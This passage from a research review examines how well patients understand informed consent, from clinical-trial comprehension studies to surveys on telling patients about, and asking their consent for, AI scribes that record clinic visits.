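Closed questions are easier partly because people can guess. If a share k of patients know the answer and the rest pick at random from c options, the share who answer correctly is k + (1 − k)/c. So if 75% of patients get a true-or-false question right, perhaps 50% know the answer. If the question has four options, that figure rises to about 67%. A "don't know" option reduces guessing but probably doesn't eliminate it.

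*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of people asked to join clinical trials or to enrol their children. In studies that used open rather than closed questions, fewer participants understood the trial's purpose, knew that joining was voluntary, knew that they could withdraw or could name a risk. Tam and colleagues think closed questions may overstate understanding. Open questions can understate it, since some people understand more than they can put into words.

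Researchers also tested people at different times, some within an hour of the consent discussion and others years later. People tested later were less likely to be able to name a risk or to understand confidentiality. Someone who fails a test after two years may still have understood when he signed, and his consent depends on what he understood then.

Most of these tests relied on memory. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, describe an exception, an Italian study by Ponzio and colleagues that let patients look up the answers in the consent form. All the patients correctly answered that they could withdraw at any time. A hospital can use such a test to check whether patients can find information in its form, but the test doesn't show whether they had that information in mind when they agreed.

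Asking people how well they understand is much less reliable than testing them. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report that Bertoli and colleagues questioned 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina about the trials they had joined. About half (51.4%) rated their own knowledge as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. More than four in five recalled reading the whole form. Patients' own ratings of how well they understand scribes therefore can't replace a test.

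### What trial participants understood

The table shows the pooled results from Tam and colleagues next to the lowest and highest results that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska found in 14 studies. Randomization means assigning each participant to a treatment by chance.

| What participants had to know | Pooled share who knew it (95% confidence interval) | Lowest and highest in the 14 studies |
|---|---|---|
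| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% (70.6–80.3) | 63–100% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% (67.9–80.5) | 54–96% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% (63.5–75.1) | 70–100% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% (57.4–75.4) | 7–100% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% (55.3–75.7) | 29–100% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% (43.3–65.0) | no range given |
| Randomization | 52.1% (41.3–62.7) | 10–96% |

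Of the 14 studies in the right-hand column, 12 are also in the pool that Tam and colleagues analysed, so the column is not independent confirmation. Understanding also varied widely within individual studies. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska note that in one malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that joining was voluntary. In a Canadian study, 49% of rheumatology patients understood what a placebo was, compared with 13% of eye patients. A pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to how well patients at any particular clinic understand consent forms.

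In the data Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report, the share of patients who understood randomization, risks and side effects ranged from very few to nearly all. In a study in Botswana, 87% to 94% of participants understood the risks, and in a Swedish study more than 80% understood randomization. Their conclusion that only a small minority of patients understood these things is therefore harsher than their data support.

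In the pooled figures, people did best on the points that match what they would expect anyway. Most adults assume they can stop doing something they volunteered for. Only about half of participants grasped randomization, which goes against their expectation that doctors normally choose the treatment they think best for the patient. More participants understood the risks (67%) than could name one (55%), though the two figures come from different sets of studies.

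Each of these figures covers a single point, and fewer people will have understood every point. If understanding one point had no bearing on understanding another, about 9% of participants would have understood all six of the items in the table other than naming a risk. In practice, someone who understands one point is more likely to understand another, so the true share is probably well above 9%, but it can't exceed the 52% who understood randomization.

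Tam and colleagues found that participants' understanding had not improved over 30 years. They suggest that understanding may have already reached its maximum, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough to explain them, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect a change. Less educated participants were less likely to understand randomization or their freedom to withdraw, and critically ill participants were less likely to understand confidentiality.

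### Plainer and shorter forms

One remedy is to rewrite the form. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent to research, all tested in randomized trials. To combine tests with different scales, the review expressed each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Improved forms did far better than the other approaches, with a pooled gain of 1.73 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.47).

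The gain of 1.73 is hard to believe. If scores follow a bell curve, it means that the average reader of an improved form did better than about 96% of those who got the ordinary one. Yet only 41% of the improved forms produced a statistically significant gain, and the median gain was 3 points among the 21 for which Nishimura and colleagues list percentage scores. A few forms did much better. In one trial from 1969, a shorter form with succinct phrasing raised hospital employees' scores from 45% to 67%. But an ordinary rewrite seems to have helped a little or not at all. Stunkel, Benson and colleagues (2010), in *Comprehension and Informed Consent*, likewise found that comprehension among 138 volunteers was about the same with a concise form as with a standard one.

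Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. They started with a 21-page form that a drug company had used in a stroke-prevention trial. They cut it to 14 pages, with simpler words, shorter sentences, tables and timelines. They also wrote a 3-page version based on a draft template from the US Food and Drug Administration. Then they randomly assigned 334 American adults to one of the three forms and asked them to read it, imagine they were patients considering the trial, and answer 14 questions from memory.

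| Form | Words | Estimated reading time | Average score | Felt well or very well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 pages | 7,080 | 31 minutes | 65.7% | 93.2% |
| 14 pages | 3,941 | 17 minutes | 79.3% | 96.2% |
| 3 pages | 1,376 | 6 minutes | 69.3% | 95.9% |

Readers of the 14-page form answered about two more questions correctly than readers of the original, and about one and a half more than readers of the 3-page version. Both rewrites were at or below a sixth-grade reading level, so plain wording can't explain the difference between them. The most likely explanation is that the 3-page form left out too much, and its readers more often said they wanted to know more about the study's procedures. Almost everyone felt well informed whichever form they read, including people who had missed a third of the questions.

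The participants in this experiment weren't actually deciding whether to take a drug, which may have made them less attentive. On the other hand, Emanuel and colleagues encouraged people to read each page by putting a timer on it, which a clinic's form lacks. The trial also can't separate the effects of shorter text, simpler words and better layout, because the 14-page form had all three.

### Videos, conversations and chatbots

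Hospitals like consent videos because they can make one and show it to every patient. Flory and Emanuel reviewed the early trials of ways to improve consent in 2004. In *Study needed on consent process*, Emanuel said the data offered no evidence that videos would work. He suggested that ethics boards ask anyone who wanted to make one to test it. Nine years later, Nishimura and colleagues pooled the trials of videos and computer presentations and found a gain in understanding of 0.30 standard deviations, with a confidence interval (−0.23 to 0.84) that includes no effect.

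*Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial with similar results. The participants were 1,535 people whom Duke University had invited to join a study of obesity and heart risk. Everyone got 11 pages of text on a website. Three quarters of them also got a video of about 13 and a half minutes, in which a doctor, an actor playing a patient or an animation presented the information. Among those who agreed to join, 87.3% of the text-only group passed a short test, compared with 83.9% to 87.2% in the video groups. The videos didn't change how many people agreed, either.

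The high scores should be read with care. Gouda and colleagues tested only people who had said yes, and anyone who got five of seven questions right passed. The questions covered topics such as the right to withdraw and the chance to ask questions, which are probably easier to understand than randomization. Because scores were already high, a video had little room to raise them.

Talking to people works somewhat better. In the Nishimura review, longer discussions produced a pooled gain in understanding of 0.53 standard deviations (0.21 to 0.84). In one trial with 230 cancer patients, a telephone call from an oncology nurse raised scores from 66% to 83%. But in another trial, an extra conversation with the enrolling doctor raised HIV patients' scores only from 60% to 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

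In trials of consent for surgery and other treatments, methods that made patients do something improved understanding more often than methods that only gave them information. Of 60 methods that researchers tested between 2008 and 2018, eight quizzed patients and gave them feedback, or had them explain the information back. All eight raised scores significantly, compared with 23 of the 43 that only gave patients something to read, watch or listen to. This is encouraging, but counting significant results doesn't show how large the gains were, and none of the 52 trials was at low risk of bias.

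The largest test of asking patients to repeat the information found a small but statistically significant gain in comprehension. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) describes a trial at seven American veterans' hospitals, which randomly assigned 575 patients awaiting surgery to the usual computer-based consent or to a version with repeat back. Patients in the repeat-back group could not sign until they had satisfactorily expressed the key points in their own words. They averaged 71.4% on the comprehension test, against 68.2% for the others, a difference of less than one correct answer on a test of about 25 questions. Their consent process took 2.6 minutes longer. Patients awaiting surgery on the carotid artery in the neck gained most, scoring 73.4% against 67.7%.

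People who had just explained their operation to a clinician's satisfaction still missed more than a quarter of the questions, presumably because the test went well beyond the few points they had to repeat. Prochazka, Fink and colleagues (2014) report in *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* that nearly the same share of patients strongly agreed that the consent was easy to understand whether they repeated the information (69%) or not (67%). But more of those who repeated it felt they had heard enough about alternatives to surgery (80% against 69%).

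Chatbots could offer some of the benefits of conversation without using a clinician's time. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomized trial by Aydin and colleagues in which some patients learned about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, by asking GPT-3.0 questions. They understood the risks significantly better than patients whose doctors had explained the procedure, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. The review also covers a simulation by Teasdale and colleagues in which people discussed an operation with GPT-4 for 15 to 20 minutes. Afterward 71% felt sufficiently informed, but that isn't strong evidence that they were, because many people who feel informed then fail a test of their understanding.

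A language model that explains consent can also make things up, as an AI scribe can when it writes a note. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent content* compared AI and physician texts about drug treatment for 70 patients at a Beijing hospital. Three rheumatologists, who did not know which texts came from the model, preferred the AI texts, giving them a median score of 60 against 50 for the physicians' texts. But 27.1% of the AI texts contained fabrications, while none of the physicians' texts did. A clinic that wanted a chatbot to answer questions about its scribe would have to make sure the chatbot did not invent privacy protections.

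### Terms that people accept without reading

The participants in all these experiments at least looked at the information. Clinics often put the details about a scribe in a privacy notice or a registration form, and the research on websites suggests that few patients will read them.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" button let them skip the privacy policy, and 74% did. Those who opened the policy spent 73 seconds on it, though reading it at an average speed would have taken about half an hour. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would have taken about 15 minutes to read, and spent 51 seconds on them on average. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Obar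 and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of participants missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms. In a later NameDrop experiment, the terms demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ," and 83.4% of participants accepted.

People who declined spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than people who accepted. Reading the terms may have led them to decline, or wary people may read more.

Skipping a social network's terms is not especially foolish, since it saves half an hour and nobody expects a court to enforce a clause claiming a user's child. Obar (2016), a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner also titled *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, made a more worrying point. It argued that shorter and simpler policies would not be enough, because users see any notice as an obstacle to what they came for. One participant described "a hassle to deal with a massive amount of boring pages."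 A patient in pain has a stronger reason than most people to get past the paperwork.

Unlike a website, a clinic can have someone tell the patient the important part aloud. A clinic that says little at the visit and refers patients to its privacy notice gives up most of that advantage. If patients treat the notice as they treat other online policies, almost none of them will learn from it where their recordings go.

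### From a consent form to a question at the door

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that patients in ordinary care are unlikely to understand what they consent to any better than trial participants do, since trial staff probably explain more. That is plausible for treatment, but an AI scribe is not a treatment, and patients could find it easier or harder to understand than a trial.

Several things make consent to a scribe easier to understand than consent to a clinical trial. A scribe involves no placebo and no randomization, the ideas that trial participants found hardest. Patients have used phones and know what a recording is. Most people at a family doctor's office are not critically ill. The Duke results support this view, because that study was simpler to explain than a drug trial and most people who joined it passed the test. Most patients who heard "this will record us and write my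 notes" would probably be able to say afterward that the visit had been recorded.

A doctor's explanation of a scribe, however, is much shorter than anything in these experiments. Even the 3-page form that Emanuel and colleagues tested ran to 1,376 words, and its readers missed about 30% of the questions. A 50-word explanation takes about 20 seconds. In that time the doctor can cover the recording and the notes, but hardly the vendor, the errors, how long the company keeps the audio and what else it may do with it, and even an attentive patient won't learn about the topics she leaves out.

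A patient could ask where a scribe stores data, who can see it and what a breach would mean, but the doctor may not know. Huang and colleagues found that many of the Toronto doctors struggled to answer such concerns. They doubt that following the steps of a consent process always produces informed consent. They propose moving part of the process to an electronic form before the visit, which would give patients more time, but the website experiments suggest that many would click through the form.

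In the trial research, confidentiality is the topic closest to the vendor question, and 66% of participants understood it. That figure is probably too high for scribes, because the correct answer in a trial was that researchers would not reveal personal information, which is what most people expect of anyone in medicine. A patient who expects the same of a scribe will reasonably conclude that his words stay between him and his doctor, when in fact a company also receives the audio, even if it keeps it secret. He would expect even less that his recording might train a commercial product, and in that respect such training resembles randomization.

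Patients probably understand the recording and the notes well, the possibility of errors less well, and the vendor's role and secondary use of their data poorly unless someone raises them. This is an inference from other settings and could be wrong, particularly for younger patients, who may assume that any app sends its data to a company.

A clinic could test at low cost whether its patients understand the doctor's explanation. With about 100 patients, it could estimate the share who understand a given point to within 10 percentage points. Someone other than the doctor would question them the same day, starting with an open question about what happens to the recording and then asking closed questions. The clinic would also need to question about 100 similar patients who had not yet heard the explanation, to distinguish what patients learned from it from what they already assumed.

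If the results were poor, clinics could have patients repeat the information, as in the surgical trial. Repeating it took 2.6 minutes there, while one of the studies that Topaz and colleagues cite found that scribes saved 34 seconds a note, so doing this at every visit would take more time than the scribe saved. But an operation takes far more explaining than a scribe does. A clinic could mention the company, ask the patient one question, such as "Where does the recording go?", and correct a wrong answer, perhaps only the first time it used the scribe with that patient.

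## What patients know, want and agree to when told more

Patients can't decide where a recording goes unless they know it is being made, and many don't know whether AI plays any part in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Sixteen percent said a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% weren't sure. Of the 16%, only 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it, which is less than 4% of all adults. AARP (2026), an American organization for people over 50, found that 9% of adults aged 50 and over said a provider had explained to them that AI was part of their care.

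Those surveys asked about AI of every kind. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from Healthwatch, the body that represents patients in England, describes a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults specifically about scribes. Of the 2,795 who had been to an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of their clinicians won't have used one and others will have used one without saying so, but the poll can't distinguish these cases. Healthwatch also collected 44 stories from volunteers. One wrote that their father had expected to talk to a second doctor, when a device would be listening and taking notes. Because the stories came from volunteers, they can't establish how common such misunderstandings are.

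In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed 55 adults in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Forty had heard of AI in healthcare, but only 24 had heard of ambient AI. Six (10.9%) said they understood very well how ambient AI works in clinics, 20 said somewhat, and 28 said not really or not at all. The sample is very small, and patients can rate their understanding well above their test scores, as the rheumatology patients in Argentina did.

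### What they want to hear

In the Pew survey, 72% said a provider should tell them if AI takes notes during an appointment, compared with 81% for AI that analyzes scans and 56% for AI that schedules appointments. This bears on the argument that a scribe is just office equipment, because Millum and Bromwich tie disclosure partly to what a patient would reasonably expect to be told. A doctor who assumes that patients don't expect to hear about note-taking software is probably wrong about most of them.

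Patients may want to be told about a scribe without wanting to be asked for consent. In the Healthwatch poll, 81% wanted clinicians to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent before using it, while 11% didn't want to consent at every appointment but did want to be able to opt out. Based on the stories it received, Healthwatch thinks people care most about knowing about the scribe and being able to refuse it. An opt-out rule could provide both if the clinician actually mentioned the scribe.

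The fracture-clinic answers are a reason not to read such preferences too exactly. Asked how often they would want to give consent, 24 people chose every time the clinic used the AI and 12 chose every visit, two options that are hard to tell apart. But only 28 said they wanted to be told if the clinician was using it, so at least eight people wanted repeated requests for consent without saying they wanted to be told. Some probably hadn't thought about the subject before they got to the waiting room.

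When Lawrence and colleagues surveyed patients in New York, 99 of 103 rated how the clinic uses the audio as important or very important to their decision. The same number said this of where the audio goes, and 101 said it of who can access the audio. But calling information important takes no effort, and people tend to do so whatever the information is.

An experiment on diagnostic AI shows this tendency. Park (2024), in *Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI*, had 1,000 South Koreans read cases in which a doctor recommended surgery or a needle biopsy to check for cancer. A radiologist had read the scan in some cases and an AI tool in others. People then rated how important various facts were for deciding whether to go ahead, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). In the cases about a biopsy with an ordinary, widely used tool, every average fell between 5.2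 and 6.2. Whether the doctor had used AI averaged 5.66, compared with 5.38 for whether the doctor had referred the scan to a radiologist. People also rated the expected benefit of the biopsy as more important when AI had read the scan (6.08 against 5.75), which Park thinks may reflect general unease.

The differences are small, but they count against treating the software like a colleague the doctor can consult without telling the patient. Park had also predicted that people would care less about the AI if it was in common use or outperformed radiologists, but neither made a noticeable difference. If patients think the same way about scribes, they won't stop wanting to be told about them just because every clinic has one. That is far from certain, because a possible cancer diagnosis carries much higher stakes than a note about a knee.

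### The short description and the long one

Ratings can't show whether a fact would change anyone's decision. The New York study came closer to showing this, because it recorded how many patients would agree to a scribe after hearing a little about it and how many would after hearing more.

Lawrence and colleagues evaluated a pilot of AI scribes at a large academic medical center. They emailed 34 clinicians who had used the scribes there, and 18 let researchers watch them at work and interview them afterward. The researchers recruited 103 patients through Dscout, a commercial app that pays people to take part in studies. All 103 said they had already been to an appointment with a scribe. Each received $30 for completing a 60-minute survey about those visits and about hypothetical situations.

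After a brief description of the scribe, 84 of the 103 (81.6%) agreed to it. When the description also covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed. The number agreeing fell by 27, or about a third (32%), and chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large. More than 27 of the original 84 may have changed their minds, because the totals don't show how many of the 19 who hadn't agreed at first did so after the fuller description. If all 19 did, then 46 of the 84 must have stopped agreeing.

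The study doesn't establish that a third of the patients who agreed had misunderstood what they were agreeing to, because nobody tested what patients understood after either description. Some may have already assumed that a company would process the audio and still have balked when the consent script mentioned it, because people reasonably suspect that a script mentions something for a reason. The wording may have alarmed them more than the facts warranted. The longer description also added several details at once, so the totals can't show which of them put people off.

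The patients were also answering a survey, where saying no is much easier than refusing a doctor who is waiting to begin. Refusals are far rarer in actual clinics. Hearing two descriptions may also have encouraged people to change their answers, since they could infer from the second that the extra details ought to matter. More than four in five had a college degree and their average age was 37, so they don't resemble the patients of most clinics. This could bias the result in either direction. Educated patients may already know more about where apps send data, which would shrink the drop, or they may worry more about privacy, which would enlarge it.

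Still, the added details, or the way the researchers presented them, affected a good number of patients' decisions. If the details themselves were the reason, a clinician who knows them but gives only the short description is leaving out facts that would change some patients' answers. Millum and Bromwich would object to that, and so would Dougherty, whether or not the patient ends up understanding every detail. A randomized trial could measure how much of the drop in agreement comes from the facts. About 50 patients per description would be enough to detect a gap as large as New York's, but testing whether one detail, such as the vendor's name, lowers agreement by ten percentage points would require nearly 300 per group.

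Another result from the same survey doesn't depend on how the researchers worded the longer description. Sixty-one of the 103 patients (59.2%) did not want the clinic to share their data with the scribe's vendor. Since 84 had agreed after the brief description, at least 42 of them, or half, must have objected to something these products ordinarily do. Some may have taken "sharing" to mean giving the vendor data for its own purposes, and would not have minded a company that only processed the audio for the clinic. If so, they objected to secondary use, which consent to note-taking rarely covers.

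By the same arithmetic, at least 15 of the 57 patients who accepted the scribe after the full description didn't want the vendor to have their data either. They agreed reluctantly, as people do when they accept a side effect for the sake of a treatment. Reluctant agreement can still be authorization if the person knows what he is accepting. More than half of the patients accepted the scribe even after the full description, so telling people about the vendor would not make scribes unusable.

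The survey also asked whom patients would hold responsible if something went wrong. For medical errors linked to the scribe, 66 named the doctor and 25 named the vendor. For a data breach, 79 named the vendor and only six named the doctor. A patient who has heard only that "the computer will take notes" doesn't know about the vendor he would blame for a breach.

### Whether explaining more reassures people

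The Healthwatch poll seems to point in the opposite direction from the New York study. In the poll, 63% of respondents said an explanation of how the clinic uses their data would make them slightly or much more comfortable with a scribe, and 58% said the same of an explanation of the technology and its role in their care. The highest share, 69%, said a clear commitment from the clinician to check the scribe's work would make them more comfortable.

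The two results are compatible. The people in the poll were imagining an explanation, and most of us imagine a reassuring one. The New York patients got actual details, including some they disliked. The poll's published answers for the two explanations also range only from "much more comfortable" to "no different", plus "don't know", so nobody could say that the facts might make them less comfortable. The poll is good evidence that people want an explanation, but we can't use it to predict how they would react to being told that a company keeps their recording for a year.

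How an explanation affects people's willingness therefore depends on what it includes. Two newer experiments on medical AI were designed to separate the effects of different facts, though neither concerns scribes. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* varied what people were told about a hypothetical AI device for heart patients, to find out which facts affected their trust and acceptance. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* had people choose between medical encounters for a rash in which the AI had different features. Both papers caution that choices in an online scenario may not match what patients do in real life. The rash experiment also assumed that patients know AI is involved in their care, but nearly half of Americans don't know whether it is.

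A clinic that wanted authorization would use this kind of research to find the facts that lead patients to decline, since it has most reason to disclose those. The same research could help a clinic get high agreement by showing it which facts are most reassuring, so that it could leave out the rest.

### Approval before and after the visit

Hospitals have mostly asked patients the simpler question of whether they like the idea of a scribe or liked having one. For *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025) surveyed primary care patients at the University of California, Davis, in early 2024, before the health system introduced scribes. They emailed 9,171 people, and 1,893 completed the survey. Of these, 48% expected a scribe to improve the visit, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make the visit worse.

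The patients were judging a very short description of a tool similar to a cell phone that listens to the conversation and creates notes. It included assurances that the physician would review the notes and that the clinic would tell patients about the device, but it did not mention a vendor, audio storage or possible errors. Leiserowitz and colleagues kept it simple so that people with limited literacy could follow it, and they acknowledge that some may have wanted a more detailed explanation.

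Even so, patients thought of many of the problems themselves. Of 1,330 comments about concerns, 39% were about the accuracy of the notes, 15% about privacy and security, and 13% about being recorded. Of 1,567 comments about benefits, 42% expressed hope for a more human conversation, the most common hope, and 28% expressed hope for accuracy. About a fifth of respondents had complained that visits felt impersonal while the doctor typed, and some patients said they often found mistakes in their doctors' existing notes.

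People over 50 were heavily overrepresented, making up about 87% of respondents but only about 45% of the clinics' patients. Unfavorable views were more common among those aged 50 or younger (24%) than among older respondents (18%), but reweighting the answers to match the clinics' age mix would raise the overall unfavorable share only from 19% to about 21%. The views of the four in five people who didn't complete the survey are a bigger unknown.

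*Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,202 patients at Stanford after visits in which the clinician had used a scribe. Of these patients, 73.6% would like the same clinician to use it again, 18.9% would not and 7.5% didn't answer. About 70% found it helpful. The survey questions called the scribe a "secure recording AI tool", which reassured patients about security while asking their opinion. Three in five respondents were 70 or older, and the response rate is unknown.

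The minority of Stanford patients who didn't want the scribe again deserve more attention than the majority. There were 416 of them, one in five of those who answered the question. Clinicians had to tell patients about the recording, and patients who declined the scribe never got these questions, so all 416 had been through a visit with it running. Some may have agreed willingly and then disliked the experience. Others may never have wanted the scribe but gone along with it, which is the kind of submission that Faden and Beauchamp distinguish from authorization. Shah and colleagues didn't ask patients for their reasons, or about privacy, trust or accuracy.

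The next table shows these results alongside those from the fracture clinic and the Healthwatch poll. The questions differ too much for the percentages to be averaged into one figure for public support.

| Survey | What people judged | For | Neutral or no answer | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiserowitz and colleagues | How a scribe would affect future visits | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| Kathiramalai and colleagues | How likely they were to opt in | 48% | 28% | 24% |
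| Healthwatch | The government's plan to introduce scribes across healthcare | 38% | 20% | 37% |
| Shah and colleagues | Having the same clinician use a scribe again | 73.6% | 7.5% | 18.9% |

None of these columns measures informed consent. Satisfaction is a judgment about how a visit went, and patients can be satisfied or dissatisfied whether or not they agreed to be recorded. *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (Patel, Stout and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 8,120 surveys from patients at Emory University's clinics and compared visits with and without a scribe. It examined six areas, including the doctor's attention and the quality of the after-visit summary, but not whether patients had agreed to the scribe or knew what it did. Patients were slightly more satisfied with the time the doctor spent with them when there was a scribe (odds ratio 1.13, 95% confidence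 interval 1.01 to 1.26), and the other five areas showed no detectable difference. If the six comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one would reach statistical significance by luck would be about one in four.

Patients can be comfortable with an AI scribe as they picture it without accepting everything the product does. In New York, 77 of 103 patients said they were comfortable or very comfortable with their doctor using one, but at least 35 of those 77 didn't want the vendor to have their data.

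Stated willingness is the closest to consent because it concerns a decision. But it is a prediction about a future choice, and in New York it varied by 26 percentage points depending on the description people were given. A survey that reports willingness but not what people were told or what they understood leaves out the two things that the validity of their consent would most depend on. Such surveys still suggest that perhaps a fifth of patients would rather not have a scribe, so staff at a clinic where almost nobody refuses should consider whether patients feel free to refuse.

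### What patients would leave unsaid

Some patients who agree to a scribe protect themselves by saying less. In the New York survey, 65 of 103 respondents said a scribe wouldn't change their behavior at a routine physical examination. But 36 (35.0%) said they would censor what they said about mental health, 42 (40.8%) about sexual health and 53 (51.5%) about illicit activity. Gerke and Simon's patient XY likewise kept quiet about cannabis and mushrooms once the scribe was on. Eighty respondents wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks.

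The Healthwatch poll found the same pattern in how comfortable people were with scribes. Almost half of respondents (48%) were comfortable with one at a routine health check, compared with 29% for a conversation about sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. Even at the fracture clinic, where most conversations are presumably about injuries, 16 of 54 people agreed that they would be less open about their concerns. *The Human Factors in the Adoption of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technology* (2024), a University of Waterloo thesis, also found that some patients held back because of the recording. Some worried that their doctors would hold back too, for fear of being sued.

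These are mostly people's predictions of their own behavior, and a patient describing a symptom may forget about the microphone. Patients also kept secrets from doctors before scribes existed. But if even a small part of the effect is real, some patients who consent will tell their doctors less, and consent rates don't measure that. The doctor would see a recorded consent and a note that looks complete, and wouldn't know what was missing.

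It also makes a single yes at the start of the visit poorly suited to what comes up later. A woman who agrees to a scribe for a blood pressure check may want, ten minutes later, to talk about her husband's violence. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients agree to a scribe for some kinds of visit and not others, and Healthwatch wants clinicians to switch it off for sensitive topics on request. Huang and colleagues, who saw a need for consent to continue through the visit, propose a visible pause control and a clear sign of when the scribe is recording. A pause button helps most if the clinician offers to use it. Otherwise the patient has to ask, which signals that something sensitive is coming before she has decided whether to say it.

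People's comfort also depends on what the software does with their words. In New York, 63.1% were comfortable with a scribe that wrote routine notes, 42.7% with AI that supported the reasoning in a treatment plan and 30.1% with AI that supported a diagnosis. In the Healthwatch poll, 45% were comfortable with recording, transcribing and summarizing, and 37% with letters written after the appointment. A vendor that adds such functions later can't assume that patients who accepted the note-taking will accept them too.

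### When to ask, and who should do it

Patients at UC Davis tended to want to hear about the scribe early. When asked the best time to learn about it, 43% chose when they make the appointment, 32% on reaching the examination room and 15% on arriving at the clinic. When asked how they wanted to be told, with more than one answer allowed, 57% chose a conversation, 45% email, 28% text message and 24% a brochure. An email at booking and a brief conversation in the examination room would suit most of them.

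The New York clinicians saw problems with every option. One called consent plus an explanation "a waste of time" when doctors are counting the seconds of a visit. Another asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A third found that patients sometimes wondered why they were being asked, and that asking made them suspicious. Some wanted consent handled by reception staff or through the patient portal. Others preferred to ask just before recording, because anything else felt "sneaky". One patient suggested that the front desk ask, so that nobody felt pressured into saying yes.

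Some of the clinicians avoided the problem by choosing whom to ask, using a "gut feeling" about which patients wouldn't like a scribe. Age would be an unreliable guide. At UC Davis the youngest patients had the most doubts, but at the fracture clinic people aged 60 and over were the most likely to want no AI at all (8 of 21, against 4 of 18 aged 18 to 44 and none of 15 aged 45 to 59). The fracture clinic numbers are small, so that pattern may be due to chance.

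The doctor's influence on consent is also hard to predict. In the Waterloo study, patients were more willing to consent when they already knew the physician. At the fracture clinic, 19 people said a clinician's recommendation would make them more likely to consent, 29 said it would make no difference and six said it would make them less likely. Trust in the doctor is also little reason to trust the vendor, since many of the New York clinicians wanted to know more about how the company handled data before using the product with patients.

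Lawrence and colleagues recommend a two-step opt-in process. The clinic would explain the scribe before the visit, through the portal or at the front desk, and the clinician would confirm the patient's answer in the room. This process would be separate from the general consent-to-treatment form and would cover the vendor's role, privacy and how to withdraw. The tiered form designed in the Waterloo thesis goes further by letting patients control different uses of their data separately. Patients and physicians received it well, but their approval doesn't show that they understood it.

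Two steps would give patients time to think and spare the doctor most of the explaining. They would also let patients refuse without having to do it face to face, provided the clinician accepts their first answer, which XY's doctor did not.

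## What happens when clinicians ask

Many clinicians say they use a scribe without asking for consent. In the August 2025 survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 89 of the 141 British general practitioners (GPs) who reported using one (63%, 95% confidence interval 54.9 to 70.6) said they routinely got consent first. The other 52 may have told patients about the scribe without asking them, which NHS England allows. One GP described notices throughout the practice, including on the doors and desks of the consulting rooms. Another didn't ask because she had never asked to use a dictaphone, although a dictaphone records only the doctor. The published figures don't separate GPs who gave notice from GPs who said nothing.

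The share was similar in New Zealand in early 2024. In *Using AI scribes in New Zealand primary care consultations*, Ballantyne, Style and colleagues (2025) found that 35 people, or 59% of those who answered the question, sought patients' consent. About 59 people must have answered, but only 53 respondents had ever used a scribe with a patient, so the share among users is probably somewhat higher.

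In a second British survey, *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) questioned 598 GPs in September and October 2025 and found that 40% used scribes, against 14% of the 1,003 GPs in the August survey. Use can't have nearly tripled in a few weeks, so the gap probably reflects who answered. The two teams recruited volunteers through different online panels, and the 63% could also be far from the true figure for British GPs as a whole. Derksen and colleagues give no figures on consent or refusal, and they call for research to clarify what consent requires. When asked what they used the scribe for, 20 of the 216 current users who answered mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as refining a diagnosis, which a patient who agreed only to note-taking has not agreed to.

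Doctors' reports about themselves may also be too favorable. "Routinely" could mean every patient or most of them, and doctors know that asking every patient sounds better. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* describes an American pilot in which clinicians confirmed consent with the patient and everyone else in the room before recording. Yet Lawrence and colleagues, summarizing the same study, say that clinicians varied in how and when they informed patients, and that many were unsure what the consent requirements were. Nobody can use the scribe's recordings to check whether doctors asked, because a doctor who asks properly does so before switching the scribe on.

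### What doctors say and how long it takes

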